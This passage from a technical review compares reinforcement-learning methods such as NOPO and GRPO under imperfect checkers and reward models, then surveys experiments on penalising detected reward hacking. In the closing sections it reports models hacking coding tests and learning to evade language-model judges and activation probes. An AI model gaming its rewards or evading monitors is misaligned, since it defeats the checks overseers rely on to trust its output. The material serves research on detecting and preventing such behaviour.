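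With one answer per problem, GRPO was clearly better. It solved 37% of CodeContests problems, compared with 27% for NOPO, and on LiveCodeBench NOPO fell slightly below the untrained model. GRPO therefore improved real accuracy even though some wrong answers were rewarded. NOPO's advantage is useful to someone who can pick the right answer out of many, but the partial check used in training may not be good enough to pick it.

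The main comparison uses the same problems for training and testing, although training uses only the partial checks, so the transfer results are more convincing. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5 at pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7 for the base model and 23.3 for GRPO.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on TACO with parts of the method removed. On three other programming benchmarks, the base model's average pass@16 was 32.8. Plain suppression of failures raised it to 38.7, the NPO loss to 38.5, and the NPO loss with the group weight to 41.4. Most of the gain came from suppressing failures, and the NPO loss improved on plain suppression only with the group weight. Exponents of 0.5 and 2 both gave 39.6.

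### Why training on failures might help

NOPO's success is harder to explain than it first appears. As with any pass-or-fail reward, suppressing failures raises the probability of passing, and wrong answers that pass can share in the gain. If u is the probability of passing, the average NOPO update at the start of training is

(G − 1)/G · u · (gradient of u)

On average, NOPO therefore trains the model to pass the partial check, as GRPO does. It differs from GRPO in giving more weight to problems where the model already passes often.

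The share of passing answers that were wrong, though, rose after training on CodeContests with GRPO and fell from 20.7% to 16.6% after training with NOPO. One possible reason is that the random drift described earlier is weaker when a model trains only on failures. If a right answer and a shortcut both pass, this drift can make the shortcut dominant by chance. The experiments do not isolate this effect, and NPO's fading push could also contribute.

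NOPO can also become unstable. Xu and colleagues report that long training dominated by negative updates can make entropy diverge, so they trained for at most 150 steps and evaluated the last checkpoint saved before any divergence.

In RePULSe, the group weight would have little effect on ordinary prompts, where nearly all of the policy's samples are acceptable and c/G is close to one. On an adversarial prompt that makes most replies harmful, the weight would weaken suppression where it is needed most.

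### When a checker rejects correct answers

A checker may instead accept only right answers but reject some of them. For example, one that compares text may reject 0.125 when the answer key gives 1/8. *TinyV* (2025) attributes such false rejections in mathematics mainly to natural language in the model's answer or in the key, and reports that correcting them made reinforcement learning more effective. Training only on rejected answers is a poor choice with such a checker, because only its rejections can be wrong.

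Improving the model makes this worse. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of right ones.

| Model's true accuracy | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

When 99% of the model's answers are correct, most suppressed answers are right answers that the checker rejected, even though the checker's error rate has not changed. That rate can also rise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, especially when the policy becomes stronger. Checkers that use a language model were more accurate on fixed test sets but easier to hack during training.

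The damage depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises the effect in one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects, and let J be the average reward of right answers minus the average reward of wrong ones. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, J is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average and training makes the model worse.

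Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. Errors that the policy can learn to exploit are more dangerous. If a certain kind of wrong answer reliably passes, training can plateau or collapse, sometimes even when such answers are rare at first.

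Changing the training algorithm may not help much. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared GRPO with five newer methods, including DAPO, on noisy data. None did significantly better than GRPO, and results on AIME showed signs of collapse after 400 steps.

When false rejections consistently fall on one kind of correct answer, training can make the model stop giving that kind of answer altogether. Suppose a model gives the right answer as a fraction 45% of the time and as a decimal 45% of the time, and is wrong the other 10%. The checker rejects every decimal. If each kind of answer has its own logit, suppressing the rejected answers lowers the decimal's logit 4.5 times as fast as the wrong answer's. Accuracy need not fall here, because the model can switch to fractions, but it can fall on problems where the model has no accepted way to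 give the right answer.

False rejections are a bigger problem when real failures are very rare. Suppose a reward model scores one acceptable reply in 10,000 below the threshold η, while one reply in a million is harmful. Then about 99% of the replies targeted for falling below η are acceptable. A developer who measures success by counting outputs below η would count the removal of those acceptable replies as an improvement too.

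Reward models can make mistakes that are hard to predict. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2024) describes a reward model that gave two empty summaries very different scores. One scored 6.66, above the trained policy's average of 6.13. Such errors can turn a negative advantage into a positive one, so that training reinforces an output it should suppress. Byun and Perrault added a second loss to PPO, adapted from classification with noisy labels, and this version earned higher rewards than ordinary PPO on two text tasks. For an action with a positive advantage, the second loss pushes hardest when the action's probability is one half and only weakly when the action is rare, so it would do little to restore a rare, acceptable output.

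Another approach is to estimate the checker's error rates and correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two such corrections, and both improved training with artificial and real errors. They estimated the false-rejection rate during training through an appeals process. Xu and colleagues object that the false-acceptance rate rises as the policy learns to satisfy partial checks, so an estimate may soon be out of date.

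To protect acceptable outputs from reward errors, RePULSe could score the proposal's outputs with a second reward model and suppress only those that both models score low. This safeguard would fail when both models wrongly score an acceptable output low. None of these studies tests it.

### Penalising detected misbehaviour

If a developer penalises misbehaviour whenever a detector finds it, the model may stop misbehaving or learn to avoid detection. Several recent experiments on reward hacking test which of these happens, and the results depend heavily on the detector.

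Khalifa and colleagues had an exact detector, because every hack in their task requires a file change that a simple comparison reveals. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. They reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 in separate runs. Hacking fell below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of problems the model really solved kept improving. The effect carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, the share of passing answers that cheated was 15% with the penalty and 38% without it.

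Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned a reward of 0.25, while a failed attempt earned zero. Policy gradient therefore still favours the hack on problems that the model cannot solve honestly. Removing the hacks from the earlier fine-tuning data worked even better, although they made up only 1.2% of it. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any method tested.

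Imperfect detectors gave much worse results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They penalised answers flagged by a language-model judge or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model learned to evade the detectors.

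A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly reversing 10% or 30% of the true labels. These worked at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. They estimate that with random errors at 90% accuracy, a hack receives an average reward of 0.8 and an attempt to solve the problem receives about 1.25. The model therefore gets less reward for hacking, and the errors have no pattern it can exploit.

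Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased the risk of evasion. In the setup with the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the model from changing its activations to evade probes, but hacks that the probes already missed could still spread. Dropping answers brought no benefit with judges.

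*hacktrace* (2026) also shows how much the choice of detector matters. Late in training, 46% of passing answers were cheats when the penalty came from a detector based on word frequencies, compared with 1.5% when it came from a detector trained on how programs behave. By then, the word-based detector usually rated cheats as less suspicious than honest answers. The estimate of that detector's accuracy is uncertain because the remaining cheats came mostly from a few runs.

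Updating the penalties as training proceeds can help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that finds new kinds of hacking during training and adds penalties for them. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better responses than using the reward model alone. But the method can only penalize hacks that have already appeared in the model's outputs.

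These experiments changed the reward or dropped answers, and none used a separate suppression term with a learned proposal. Their results probably still apply, because adding a suppression term is equivalent on average to penalising low-reward outputs. A learned proposal would help find rare hacks that the detector flags, but not undetected ones, since those score high.

The behavior that replaces a detected hack depends on what else the model can do. Suppose a model uses a detectable hack in 60% of its outputs, uses an undetectable hack in 5%, solves the problem honestly in 5%, and fails in 30%. If suppression removes the detectable hack and the other outputs keep their proportions, the undetectable hack and the honest solution both rise to 12.5%. Policy gradient then reinforces them equally. If honest solutions made up 50% instead, most of the reinforcement would go to them. This fits another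 result from Wong and colleagues, who found that every unmonitored run on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on easier ones.

The measured rate of bad outputs would fall whether the model became honest or just harder to catch, so the evaluation needs a check that was not used in training. A second judge only partly solves this. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Hidden tests are more independent, where they exist. Where they don't, people would need to read a sample of the policy's high-scoring outputs, because the suppression term almost never samples them.
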